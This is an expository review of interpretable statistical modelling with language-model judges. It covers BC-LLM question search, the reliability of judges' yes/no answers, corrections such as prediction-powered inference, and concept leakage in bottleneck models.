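The fraction compares how well the two versions predict the held-out labels after learning their weights from *S*. Suppose the old question gives the actual outcomes of four held-out patients a joint probability of 0.105, and the candidate gives them 0.168. The ratio is 1.6, so the candidate replaces the old question. If the two questions were swapped, the ratio would be 0.625, and the method would still accept the worse question with that probability, because four patients are weak evidence. With 400 held-out patients, a question that lowers the average log-probability per label by only 0.01 is accepted with probability e⁻⁴, or about 2%.

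BC-LLM first has a language model extract short phrases from each clinical note, because the model can't usefully read hundreds of notes at once. A regression on half *S* then finds the phrases that best predict what the remaining questions leave unexplained. If these phrases include "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury", the language model might propose "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?". In practice, it proposes ten candidates at a time and gives each a probability, which is used in a longer version of the acceptance formula. The judge answers all ten questions about a note in one call.

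Feng and colleagues argue that BC-LLM needs far fewer language-model calls than a fixed list of hundreds or thousands of questions. With five questions and five rounds, it makes 25 calls per example, covering 250 candidates in batches of ten. A fixed list of 370 questions, batched the same way, would need only 37 calls, so much of the saving comes from batching. The more important advantage is that BC-LLM adapts its candidates to the data.

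### What the theorem covers

Feng and colleagues prove that BC-LLM eventually finds the best questions even if the language model's proposals are poor. For a set *c* of *K* questions, define

*L*(*c*) = max over θ of E[log *p*(*Y* | *X*, θ, *c*)]

This is the average log-probability that the best possible weights give to the true label. Let *C*\* be the set of questions with the highest *L*, in any order. If the method ran forever on *n* examples, it would spend some share π(*C*\*) of its time on that set. The theorem states that

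inf π(*C*\*) → 1 in probability as *n* → ∞

where the infimum covers every long-run distribution that the method could settle into. In words, with enough labelled examples the method spends almost all its time on the best set of questions.

The proof assumes that the best set of questions is unique apart from its order and beats every other set by some fixed margin Δ. It also assumes that the pool of possible proposals is finite, though it may grow with the data, and that the language model proposes a suitable missing question with probability at least η, whichever questions the program currently has. Apart from a factor for the size of the pool, the time spent on wrong sets shrinks like e^(−*n*Δ)/η*ᴷ*. The method can therefore work even if the language model rarely proposes the right question, as long as it sometimes does. The theorem describes an endless run, while the experiments used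 five rounds.

The proof treats each question as a fixed function φ of the input and the judge's answers as exact, so it does not model wrong answers. Feng and colleagues describe the method as rigorous even though language models hallucinate, but this holds only for hallucinations in proposing questions, not in answering them. If the judge always makes the same mistakes, the theorem still applies, but the "best" questions are then the ones that predict best given this judge's answers.

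The search may settle on the wrong question if the judge answers the right one less accurately. Suppose every smoker in a study returns to hospital and nobody else does. Doctors describe smoking in many ways, so the judge correctly classifies only 80% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers. It always recognises a cough, which 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have. The answers about coughing then match the outcome for 90% of patients, and the answers about smoking for 80%. If the program may ask only one question, BC-LLM will settle on coughing, and more data will make that choice more certain.

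Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to account for unreliable image annotations. A detector gives each concept a confidence score, and the program keeps the concepts that score above a threshold. Li and Huai choose the threshold on separate images by *conformal risk control*, which keeps the expected value of a loss below a chosen limit without assuming a particular distribution of the data. It does assume that new images are of the same kind as those used to choose the threshold.

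They control three losses. The first is low if the concepts match the image better than other classes' concepts do, the second if the concepts cover the range of candidates for the class, and the third if the concepts differ from each other. Neural networks compute all three from similarities between images and words or between words. None of the losses measures whether an annotation matches what the image shows, so the guarantee could hold even if many annotations were false. The gap in BC-LLM's theorem remains open.

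### Birds, notes and heart patients

Feng and colleagues first tested BC-LLM on photographs of birds. Each of 37 tasks was to distinguish the species within one family. To make the search harder, they told the language model only to find questions that predict *Y*, without saying that the labels were species. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions for two language models.

| Source of the questions | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
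|---|---|---|
| BC-LLM | 68.0 | 66.5 |
| One round of proposals from key phrases | 64.0 | 58.3 |
| Proposals from misclassified examples | 53.8 | 64.0 |
| Fixed list of 370 questions | 55.5 | not tested |

A regression on 312 human-annotated features scored 65.8%, and ResNet50, an image network with a retrained last layer, scored 66.4%. BC-LLM scored highest, at 68.0%, but the interval around its score runs from 61.4% to 74.7%, so it may not be better than either. Its lead over the learning-from-mistakes method also depends heavily on the language model, shrinking from 14.2 points to 2.5 with Claude.

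The second test used real clinical notes with invented outcomes, so the researchers knew the right questions. The outcome depended on whether the note mentioned alcohol, smoking or recreational drugs and whether it implied that the patient was unemployed or retired. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the outcome as well as a regression that used those five questions, and it recovered the questions better than the competing methods. The test suits BC-LLM because the researchers generated the outcomes with a logistic regression, the same kind of model that BC-LLM fits.

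The third test, the hospital project, revised a model that used laboratory values and other tabular data to predict which heart failure patients would be readmitted. BC-LLM kept this model's risk score as an input and added four questions about the discharge notes. It trained on 1,000 patients. On 500 others, the chance that a readmitted patient scored above one who wasn't rose from 0.60 to 0.64. Questions from a single round of proposals or from misclassified examples gave 0.59. The interval for BC-LLM, 0.58 to 0.70, includes the old model's 0.60, so the improvement could be due to chance.

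The clinicians' ratings are more encouraging. Four of them rated every feature's relevance to readmission from 1 to 3, without knowing which method had produced it. BC-LLM's questions averaged 2.5, and no other method's features averaged more than 2.1. Some questions covered facts that the hospital's tables rarely contain, such as substance dependence. Others covered things the hospital could change, such as whether the patient had a follow-up appointment.

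### From a vector back to words

Zhong and colleagues avoid many model calls by searching for a vector first and then for words. A network turns each text *x* into an embedding *eₓ*, a vector of length 1. During the search, another vector of length 1, φ̃, replaces the predicate φ, and the dot product φ̃ · *eₓ* replaces the answer. The dot product is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. It changes smoothly, unlike a yes/no answer, so gradient descent can improve φ̃ in small steps without calling the judge.

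To put the best vector into words, the program sorts a sample of texts by their dot products with it and asks a language model what the high-scoring texts have in common. If they are mostly match reports, the model might suggest "is sports-related". The judge then decides whether each suggested predicate is true of each text in the sample. The program keeps the five suggestions whose answers correlate best with the dot products and uses the one that fits the data best. After finding a full set of predicates, it removes the least useful one, searches for a replacement in the same way and repeats this ten times.

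The method works for several kinds of statistical model, because many of them can use weighted sums of answers. Two of the three that Zhong and colleagues tested start from the formula

*p*(*x* | φ, *w*) ∝ exp(Σ *wₖ* ⟦φ*ₖ*⟧(*x*))

which makes texts with a high weighted sum more probable. For *clustering*, each text gets a very large weight on one predicate and zero on the rest, so a cluster consists of texts for which its predicate is true. For a *time series*, the weights change gradually from one text to the next, with a penalty on sudden jumps. *Classification* uses logistic regression, with separate weights for each class.

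Zhong and colleagues applied all three to conversations with chatbots. The clustering model found a group of users "requesting graphic design prompts", where an older method that describes topics by their most common words produced "ar prompt description detailed". The time series showed a growing share of requests for stories and other creative writing. They used the classifier to compare Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus, which users rated about equally. It showed that users preferred Llama for open-ended questions and Claude for technical questions and code, which matched what the rating platform's operators had found by hand.

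A stricter test used datasets with known topics and measured how well the learned predicates reproduced them, by F1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The clustering model averaged 0.64 over five datasets. It scored 0.56 without the vector search and 0.53 without the repeated replacements. A language model that only proposed predicates after reading samples scored 0.27. Ordinary clustering of the embeddings scored 0.65 but does not name the clusters. Some of the learned predicates were close to the known topics but did not match them exactly. On one dataset, the model learned "music" instead of "artist", and a single predicate about species covered both plants and animals.

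The search depends on the embedding. When Zhong and colleagues replaced it with one that carries no information about which texts are similar, the clustering score fell to 0.50. So a property that the embedding barely represents will be hard to find, even if a judge could easily recognise it. BC-LLM similarly can't easily find a property that none of its key phrases mention. Feng and colleagues didn't include the vector method in their comparisons, so it is unclear whether it or BC-LLM finds better questions.

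Better language models have not yet made such searches unnecessary. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, judges compare items in pairs and a statistical model combines the reasons they give. This method recovered the relevant features significantly better than asking GPT-5.4 for them directly, even with its reasoning set to high.

### When several sets of questions fit

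Even a perfect search may find many good sets of questions. Statisticians call the collection of models that perform almost as well as the best one the *Rashomon set*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the best model has loss *L*₀, the set contains every model with a loss of at most *L*₀ + ε, where ε is a small tolerance. One model might classify a bird by its wing pattern and another, equally accurate, by the shape of its beak. Reading the weights of one model shows how it works, but not that another model using different features is just as accurate.

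Ludan and colleagues ran their search five times on the same restaurant data. Most runs found questions about the food, service, atmosphere and menu, but the mean squared error ranged from 0.29 to 0.48. Both of the best runs included a question that nearly restates the label, such as one about the restaurant's overall quality. The choice of run therefore affects both the accuracy and the explanation.

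BC-LLM addresses this by keeping many sets of questions instead of one. It averages their predictions and reports how often each question appears. In the simulated notes, it kept several versions of the smoking question that fit the data almost equally well. In the hospital study, a history of drug use appeared in 76% of the sets, hypertension in 47% and scheduled follow-up appointments in 29%, so drug use is a safer finding than appointments. These shares are rough, however, because they seem to come from only 17 sets. Every share that Feng and colleagues report for the hospital is a multiple of 1/17.

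The shares can also understate a concept's importance when the same question can be worded in several ways. If five wordings of the smoking question are equally good, each might appear in only 20% of the sets even though smoking matters in all of them. Feng and colleagues therefore group similar questions in a tree diagram before interpreting the shares.

Posterior uncertainty also measures something different from the size of the Rashomon set. Suppose two sets of questions differ by 0.001 in their average log-probability per example, which no user would notice. With 10,000 examples, the likelihood of the better set is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times that of the other, so the posterior puts almost all its weight on the better set. Both sets are still in the Rashomon set for any ε above 0.001. A confident posterior therefore doesn't show that only one explanation fits, especially in large datasets.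 BC-LLM's theorem avoids this issue by assuming that a single set is best.

*Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shihan Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to look for the alternatives deliberately. Several image models are trained at once, sharing one large network but each with its own small additions. The training rewards accuracy but penalises the models for giving the same image similar concept scores. An expert can then choose the model with the most sensible reasons, or have the program decline to decide when the models disagree.

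All these models use the same list of concepts, so the ambiguity doesn't come only from the choice of questions. If two models disagree on whether a bird has a striped wing, at least one is wrong, yet both can belong to the Rashomon set as long as their total loss stays within the tolerance. Some of the alternative explanations may therefore rest on incorrect scores for the image.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite approach and fixes the library of concepts before training. Different training runs still produce different weights, but their predictions can all be explained in the same terms, which makes the runs easier to compare. As with any fixed list, if the library lacks the concept that matters, every run will miss it.

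## How reliable is a language model's answer to one question?

Good questions don't help much if the judge model answers them badly. BC-LLM's theorem, for instance, assumes that every answer is exact. A verbal predicate is a measuring instrument, and like a bathroom scale, it can be consistently off in one direction, give different results for the same input, or change its results after it is modified. It also has a problem that scales don't have, because some questions have no settled answer.

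### How often is the answer right?

In 2024, Benara and colleagues tested the judges from their brain study on 54 datasets, each with known answers to one question, such as whether a text "contains irony" or "is about sports news". The small open models and GPT-3.5 were fairly accurate on average. They did worst on whether a text "is about math research", scoring close to the 50% expected from guessing. The texts for which the correct answer was no came from other quantitative fields and were full of numbers and notation, so the models answered yes to most of them. The same judges would probably have done well if those texts had been film reviews, so a predicate's accuracy depends on the texts it has to tell apart as well as on the question.

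Newer models do very well on clear cases. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested 59 models on sorting 1,000 invented social media posts about research into five categories, including praise, critique and sarcasm. The best low-cost models matched the reference labels on about 97–99% of posts. However, the test included only posts to which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave the same label, which removes most borderline cases. Some small models still failed badly, with Llama 3.2 3B matching only 4% of the labels on the hardest sarcastic posts.

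Results on real texts are more uneven. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) tested language models on sorting violent attacks by type. Gemini 3 Flash reached an F1 score of 0.95 for bombings, about the same as networks trained on labelled examples. For the category "Unknown", it scored 0.07, and Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V3 scored no higher than 0.09. The trained networks scored 0.61 and 0.65, because the examples showed when human coders chose "Unknown", which the word itself doesn't convey.

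Models may also rely on keywords. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), GPT-5.6-luna detected anxiety in social media posts with an F1 of 0.806, which dropped to 0.720 when the researchers removed keywords. Part of that drop may be reasonable, since a human reader would lose the same evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.846 on the full posts, so two current models can differ by 0.04 in F1 on the same question.

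The reference answers can be wrong too. McInerney and colleagues compared their judge's answers about clinical notes with the diagnosis codes in patients' records. Hospitals often record these codes inaccurately, so a correct answer could count as an error. The judge scored much better on 50 X-ray reports that a radiologist had annotated, though the questions were different.

### Why does the same question get different answers?

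In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) studied 14 yes/no questions from political science, such as whether a text concerns fiscal policy. The three researchers answered each question for 100 texts without conferring, and 13 language models followed the same written instructions.

In one experiment, researchers ran seven open models ten times on every text at temperature 1, a setting at which the software draws words at random. Gemma 3 27B changed its answer at least once on about 1% of the texts that the researchers agreed on and 2% of those they disagreed on. For GPT-OSS 20B, the figures were 11% and 41%. Repeating a question can therefore reveal doubtful cases with some models but not with others. Gemma's consistency doesn't show that its answers are correct, because a model can give the same wrong answer ten times.

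A model's answer to the same question can vary even at temperature 0. Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition, which changes with the size of the batch. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, and adding the last number gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Real models keep more digits but add far more numbers.

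According to *The Token Not Taken*, the computation can give identical results every time for a given batch, but users can't control which other requests share their batch. If a judge answers immediately, its answer can change only when "yes" and "no" are almost tied. If it reasons in writing first, there are many more words where a near-tie can occur, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that one changed word can alter everything after it.

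The most direct fix is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab published routines for this in 2025, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to adopt them. These routines don't make outputs match across different machines, since the type and number of graphics chips and the numerical precision can also change a model's output. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) studies another approach, training the model to leave a wider gap between its leading candidates. That could make answers steadier, but on a truly borderline complaint it might only hide the uncertainty.

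### What happens with a new prompt or a new model?

Nakamura and colleagues also varied the prompt by including or leaving out each of six parts, such as a definition, classification rules and a role for the model to play, which gave 2⁶ = 64 versions. For each text, they calculated the Gini impurity of the 64 answers, which is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts lead to different answers. With two possible answers, this is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of yes answers.

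On the seven questions where the human coders agreed best, GPT-OSS 20B had an average impurity of 0.04 for texts on which they were unanimous and 0.17 for the others. This means that changing the prompt changes about one answer in 25 on clear texts and one in six on contested ones. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern. Mistral 7B, the oldest model, was the exception, with 0.19 on the unanimous texts and 0.17 on the others. Its answers depended on the prompt even for texts that people found easy, so the variation in its answers is weak evidence about the texts.

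The parts of the prompt that explain the question helped more than general prompting techniques. Adding classification rules raised agreement with the human coders by about 3 percentage points, while asking the model to think step by step raised it by 0.6 points.

Changing the model has larger effects. For the same seven questions, the figures imply that two different models from the set of 13 disagree on about 8% of the unanimous texts and 27% of the others. These models range from small ones released in 2024 to GPT-5.5, so an upgrade within one family might change fewer answers. But the scores for research proposals changed so much between successive releases that it isn't safe to assume this.

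A measured accuracy therefore applies only to a particular version and date, as Haman points out. Users can detect a change by rerunning a fixed set of test cases, and borderline cases can reveal changes that randomly chosen ones miss. If an update changes 1% of all answers, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that a test set of 100 randomly chosen complaints will show no change. If the same update changes 10% of the answers to borderline complaints, a test set of 100 borderline complaints will almost certainly show a change.

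### Questions with no settled answer

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether the rule covers roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled cases surrounded by doubtful ones, and called this the *open texture* of law. In a doubtful case, the wording of the rule doesn't settle the answer, so a court has to choose one, usually by considering what the rule is for.

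Hart took the term "open texture" from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who distinguished it from vagueness. A vague word already has borderline cases, while a word with open texture may acquire new ones that nobody has imagined. "Reports a physical injury" has both problems. A customer whose hand felt warm is an obvious borderline case, but few people would anticipate a customer whose migraine started when the kettle hummed.

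Disagreement between careful people is the usual evidence that a question has no settled answer. Nakamura and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Among their coders, it ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, where two coders gave the same answer only 53% of the time.

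Alpha can be low even when people usually agree. Pairs of coders agreed on 90% of texts when judging whether diplomats' recollections discussed commercial issues, but alpha was only 0.37. Few texts discussed them, so coders who assigned the same mix of labels at random would have agreed on about 84% of texts.

Human disagreement limits the accuracy a model can be measured to have. Suppose that 80 of 100 complaints are clear and that people answer the other 20 as if by tossing a coin. Two careful people will then agree on about 90 complaints. A judge model that gets all 80 clear cases right will also match either person on about 90, so the highest measured accuracy it can be expected to reach is about 90%.

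The models came close to this limit. On the seven questions where the coders agreed more, their average alpha with each other was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven questions, the coders' alpha with each other was 0.28, and the models' alphas with the coders ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The models also had more trouble with texts that people disagreed on. On the seven questions with higher agreement, they matched one coder on 89% of the texts that the other two agreed on and on 66% of the rest.

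Specialists in the subject matter disagreed too. Five of them labelled texts for two of the questions, and they agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that the models agreed on, but only 60% of the time on texts that the models disagreed on.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to prefer careful human coders to capable models. Their evidence supports this for coders who work from the same brief instructions. However, the coders in the study had no training in the tasks, and GPT-5.5 helped write the instructions from the published articles. A trained team would probably have agreed more often, which would have raised the standard the models had to meet.

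### Does a clearer question ask the same thing?

Better instructions can settle some doubtful cases. One of the hardest questions was whether advice to American leaders during Cold War crises concerned the adversary's politics or military matters. Nakamura and colleagues added clearer definitions, rules about what to include and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the coders (alpha) rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models' agreement with the coders reached 0.54 to 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B got worse, perhaps because they couldn't follow the longer instructions.

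Rewording a question can also raise agreement by changing what the question is about. Everyone can agree on whether a complaint contains the word "burn", but the company wants to know about injuries. One way to detect this is to check whether the revision reverses the answer in any clear case, since a revision that only narrows the question settles doubtful cases and leaves the clear answers unchanged.

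Suppose the company changes "reports a physical injury" to "reports an injury that needed medical treatment". The new wording excludes the customer whose hand felt warm, but it also excludes a customer who burned her hand and cooled it under the tap, which is clearly an injury. "Reports pain or damage that lasted after contact with the product" excludes the warm hand and keeps the burn. To catch such mistakes, the company can ask the judge both the old and new versions about a set of clear cases and read every case where the answer changes.

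Even when a revision passes, someone has to decide which borderline customers get escalated. Hart warned against settling every case in advance, because rule-makers would then be deciding cases they know nothing about. Nakamura and colleagues give similar advice for coding texts. Marking every unclear text as "no" may improve agreement, but the labels may then no longer measure what the researcher had in mind.

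### How errors distort conclusions

People often use verbal predicates to compare groups, and even a small error rate can then produce a false difference. Suppose a company sells two kettles, and 10% of the complaints about each report an injury. The judge identifies all of these complaints, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the remaining complaints about kettle A and 5% of those about kettle B, whose customers often mention scalding water. The measured injury rates are then 10.9% and 14.5%. With 2,000 complaints per kettle, this difference is highly significant on a standard test (*p* < 0.001), although the judge was right about 97% of the time and the true rates are equal. Collecting more complaints would make the false difference look more certain.

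Errors unrelated to the groups have the opposite effect. If the judge reverses 10% of its answers at random, a true difference of 5 points shrinks to 4, and the company may miss it.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's conclusions. They used 18 models, with several prompts per task, to produce 13 million labels for 37 annotation tasks from published social science. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they fitted one logistic regression to the human labels and another to the model's labels, then compared the conclusions at the usual threshold of *p* = 0.05.

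| Source of labels | Wrong conclusions overall | False effects | Missed effects | Effects in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| Random labels | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% |

The false-effects column gives a share of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no effect. The next two columns give shares of the hypotheses for which the human labels did show an effect. The overall rate weights these two sets of hypotheses equally. GPT-4o produced false effects about three times as often as random labels did. Random labels are wrong equally often in every group, but a model may make more errors in one group than in another, as with the kettles.

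High accuracy reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but did not remove it. On one task, labels with an F1 of 0.96 still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. Results near the threshold were the least reliable, with error rates approaching 70%.

A dishonest researcher could also exploit the choice of model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, Baumann and colleagues found at least one combination that produced a false one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. They call such errors "LLM hacking", whether accidental or deliberate. Researchers can guard against the deliberate kind by registering their models and prompts in advance and reporting the results of every combination.

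Current models probably have lower error rates than these, since the newest ones in the study, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, came out in the spring of 2025. The method also counts a shift from *p* = 0.04 to *p* = 0.06 as a wrong conclusion, though using a second team of human coders could easily cause the same shift.

Baumann and colleagues found no link between how well people agreed on a task and how often models led to wrong conclusions. This finding and that of Nakamura and colleagues seem to conflict, but they can both be right. Nakamura and colleagues compared texts within each task, while Baumann and colleagues compared whole tasks after removing the texts on which annotators disagreed. Ambiguous texts divide both people and models, and models can still make errors that favour one group on clear texts.

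### Correcting the result with a small human sample

The company doesn't need to check every complaint by hand to correct its statistics. In *prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, people label a small random sample, and the difference between their labels and the judge's answers corrects the judge's overall average:

θ̂ = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*xᵢ*) + (1/*n*) Σ (*yⱼ* − *f*(*xⱼ*))

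The first sum covers the *N* texts that only the judge has labelled, and *f*(*x*) is the judge's answer for text *x*. The second sum covers the *n* texts that people have also labelled, and *y* is the human label.

Suppose the judge finds injuries in 1,400 of 10,000 complaints, or 14%. Staff label another 400 complaints, drawn at random from the same source, and find 44 injuries. The judge agrees with them on 380, reports an injury in 16 where staff found none, and misses 4. The correction is (4 − 16)/400 = −0.03, so the corrected estimate is 11%.

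The uncertainty comes from both samples:

SE² ≈ Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*y* − *f*)/*n* = 0.1204/10,000 + 0.0491/400 ≈ 0.000135

The standard error is therefore about 1.2 percentage points.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 14.0% | 13.3–14.7% |
| Staff labels alone | 11.0% | 7.9–14.1% |
| Judge with correction | 11.0% | 8.7–13.3% |

Using the judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't account for the judge's errors. Without the judge, staff would have to label about 730 complaints to match the corrected method's precision. How much the method reduces labeling depends on the judge's accuracy. In this example, if the judge and the staff disagreed on more than about 10% of complaints, the correction would add so much noise that the staff labels alone would be more precise. Some versions of the method therefore give an inaccurate judge less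 weight.

*Design-based supervised learning*, developed by Naoki Egami and colleagues, applies the same idea to each text, so that researchers can use the results in a regression. It replaces the label of text *i* with

*ỹᵢ* = *f*(*xᵢ*) + (*Sᵢ*/π*ᵢ*)(*yᵢ* − *f*(*xᵢ*))

where *Sᵢ* is 1 if a person checked the text and 0 otherwise, and π*ᵢ* is the probability of selecting it for checking. Because *Sᵢ*/π*ᵢ* averages 1, the judge's answer cancels out on average and leaves the human label, however bad the judge is. The researcher must know every π*ᵢ*, and none may be zero.

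This allows staff to check doubtful complaints more often. If a complaint had a 0.2 probability of being checked and staff change the judge's yes to a no, its value becomes 1 − 1/0.2 = −4. This value also makes up for four similar complaints that nobody checked, so it isn't a count of injuries in that one complaint. Comparing the two kettles using these values would, on average, show no difference.

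Baumann and colleagues tested such corrections on their own data. Mixing human labels with uncorrected model labels produced false effects in 30–38% of cases. One correction method reduced this to about 5% with only 100 human labels. However, the corrected methods missed more real effects, raising the miss rate by up to 60 percentage points. Using only the human labels worked best on average, giving wrong conclusions in about 20% of cases with 1,000 labels. More accurate judges should make methods that combine human and model labels more competitive, because the correction would then add less noise.

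These methods correct averages but don't identify which individual answers are wrong. The company may learn that its judge overstates injuries by 3 points without learning which customers it escalated by mistake.

They also assume that the human label is correct, but a complaint with no settled answer has no correct label. For such cases, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range, calculated by counting all the unsettled texts as no and then counting them all as yes. If 9% of complaints clearly report an injury and another 4% are unsettled, the injury rate lies between 9% and 13%. People identify the unsettled texts in a random sample, disagreement between models provides a guess for the rest, and the design-based formula corrects that guess. A clearer definition of injury might close the gap between the two rates, but collecting more labels won't.

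## Does the prediction depend only on the named concepts?

A program can predict from something other than the named concepts, even if a judge scores every concept correctly. For example, a score of 0.2 may carry information that a plain "no" would not, and a fitted model uses any information that reduces its error. Most research on this problem uses photographs and concept bottleneck models, partly because people can compare the concept scores with what they see in the photographs.

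### How a bottleneck model works

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues write the model as *f*(*g*(*x*)). The network *g* turns the input *x* into concept scores, and *f* turns the scores into a prediction. For a knee X-ray, *g* scores features such as bone spurs, and *f* predicts how severe the arthritis is.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In *independent* training, *g* learns to predict people's concept labels, and *f* learns to predict the outcome from those same labels. It therefore receives *g*'s imperfect scores only once the model is in use. In *sequential* training, *f* learns from *g*'s scores instead. *Joint* training fits both parts at once by minimising

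(error in the prediction) + λ × (error in the concepts)

With a small λ, *g* can distort the concepts whenever that improves the prediction. On photographs of 200 bird species, the jointly trained model misclassified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 24.0% for the independently trained model and 24.3% for the sequentially trained one.

Some of this advantage may come from distorted concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) trained models with only one concept each. Independent and sequential models did about as well as a predictor that received the concept's true value. In joint training, the network could reduce its loss by putting information about the species into the concept's score.

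Users can also correct a bottleneck model's concept scores by hand, which researchers call an *intervention*. If *g* fails to detect a bird's striped chest, the user switches that concept on and *f* recalculates the species. This helps only if *f* uses the score as a measure of the concept the user has in mind.

### Concepts without human labels

Few datasets come with human labels for every concept, so newer designs get both the concepts and the scores from other models. A language model lists concepts that might identify each class. CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, then turns each image and each concept into a vector, and a concept's score is the similarity between its vector and the image's.

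LaBo feeds these similarities directly into a linear model. A *label-free* bottleneck trains another image network to reproduce them, then fits a linear model with few non-zero weights on that network's output. VLG-CBM uses an object detector, Grounding DINO, to decide whether and where each concept appears.

A CLIP similarity measures how closely an image matches a phrase, not whether the phrase is true of the image. An image can match "gray breast" slightly better because the bird is blue, or because gray-breasted birds often sit on branches like the one in the image.

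### How a score gives away the label

Suppose a model uses the concept "has a gray breast" to distinguish indigo buntings, which are blue, from cardinals, which are red. Neither bird has a gray breast, so a person would answer 0 for both. A soft score might be 0.2 for the bunting, because blue is closer to gray than red is, and 0 for the cardinal. The final layer can then compute 10 × score − 1, which is positive for buntings and negative for cardinals. The model classifies every bird correctly, but its explanation for each bunting is that the bird has a gray breast, which is false.

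If a user notices the mistake and changes the 0.2 to 0, the prediction wrongly switches to cardinal, even though the user is right about the breast.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

*I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

where *y* is the label, *c* the true concepts, *ĉ* the model's scores and *H* the remaining uncertainty about the label. With equal numbers of buntings and cardinals, the true answer to "gray breast" leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and the soft score leaves none, so the leakage is 1 bit. In practice, researchers have to estimate both terms by training classifiers. Some of the estimates by Makonnen and colleagues came out negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

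Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, use a measure called LEAK. They sort the *k* concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For each ℓ from 1 to *k*, they train one linear classifier on the true values of the first ℓ concepts and another on the model's scores for them. If the scores predict the label better, they contain something extra. With gap(ℓ) as the difference in F1,

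LEAK = (1 / *kZ*) Σ max(gap(ℓ), 0)

where *Z* is 1 minus the average F1 from the true values. Suppose there are two concepts. The true values give an F1 of 0.5 with one concept and 0.9 with both, while the scores give 0.8 and 0.9. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, *Z* is 0.3, and LEAK is 0.3/(2 × 0.3) = 0.5. The scores have filled half of the room for improvement that the true values left.

### Do foundation models supply sound concepts?

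Debole and colleagues gave every model the same list of concepts, so only the source of the scores differed. One task was to detect a red pill shape in computer-generated scenes, and another was to predict a celebrity's gender from 39 facial attributes. In the last row of the table, LLaVA-Phi3, a small vision-language model, answered a yes/no question about each concept in the training images, and a network learned from its answers.

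| Source of the concepts | Scenes: F1 | Scenes: LEAK | Faces: F1 | Faces: LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or human labels | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| LaBo | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Label-free | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The label-free model detected the red pill almost perfectly even though its concepts were poor. A later study, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), measured how often an image with a given concept scores higher for that concept than an image without it. On the scenes, this was true of the label-free scores 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 99% for a network trained on the true labels.

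On a third task, classifying bird photographs, LEAK was only 0.01 or 0.02 for every model that used a foundation model. These low scores don't show that the models' concepts were sound, because LEAK measures only information beyond the true concept labels, and the standard labels for these photographs already identify the species almost completely. LaBo's LEAK was 0.01, but its concepts were of limited use, with an F1 for species of just 0.27.

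This test used small, older vision-language models, and current ones would probably label the images much better. But more accurate labels may not remove leakage, because even the network trained on human labels had a LEAK of 0.41 on the faces.

### Random words as concepts

*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) replaced GPT-3's descriptions of birds with phrases of one to five random English words. A classifier using 512 of these random phrases was as accurate as one using 512 sensible descriptions, but its accuracy dropped sharply when it used only 64.

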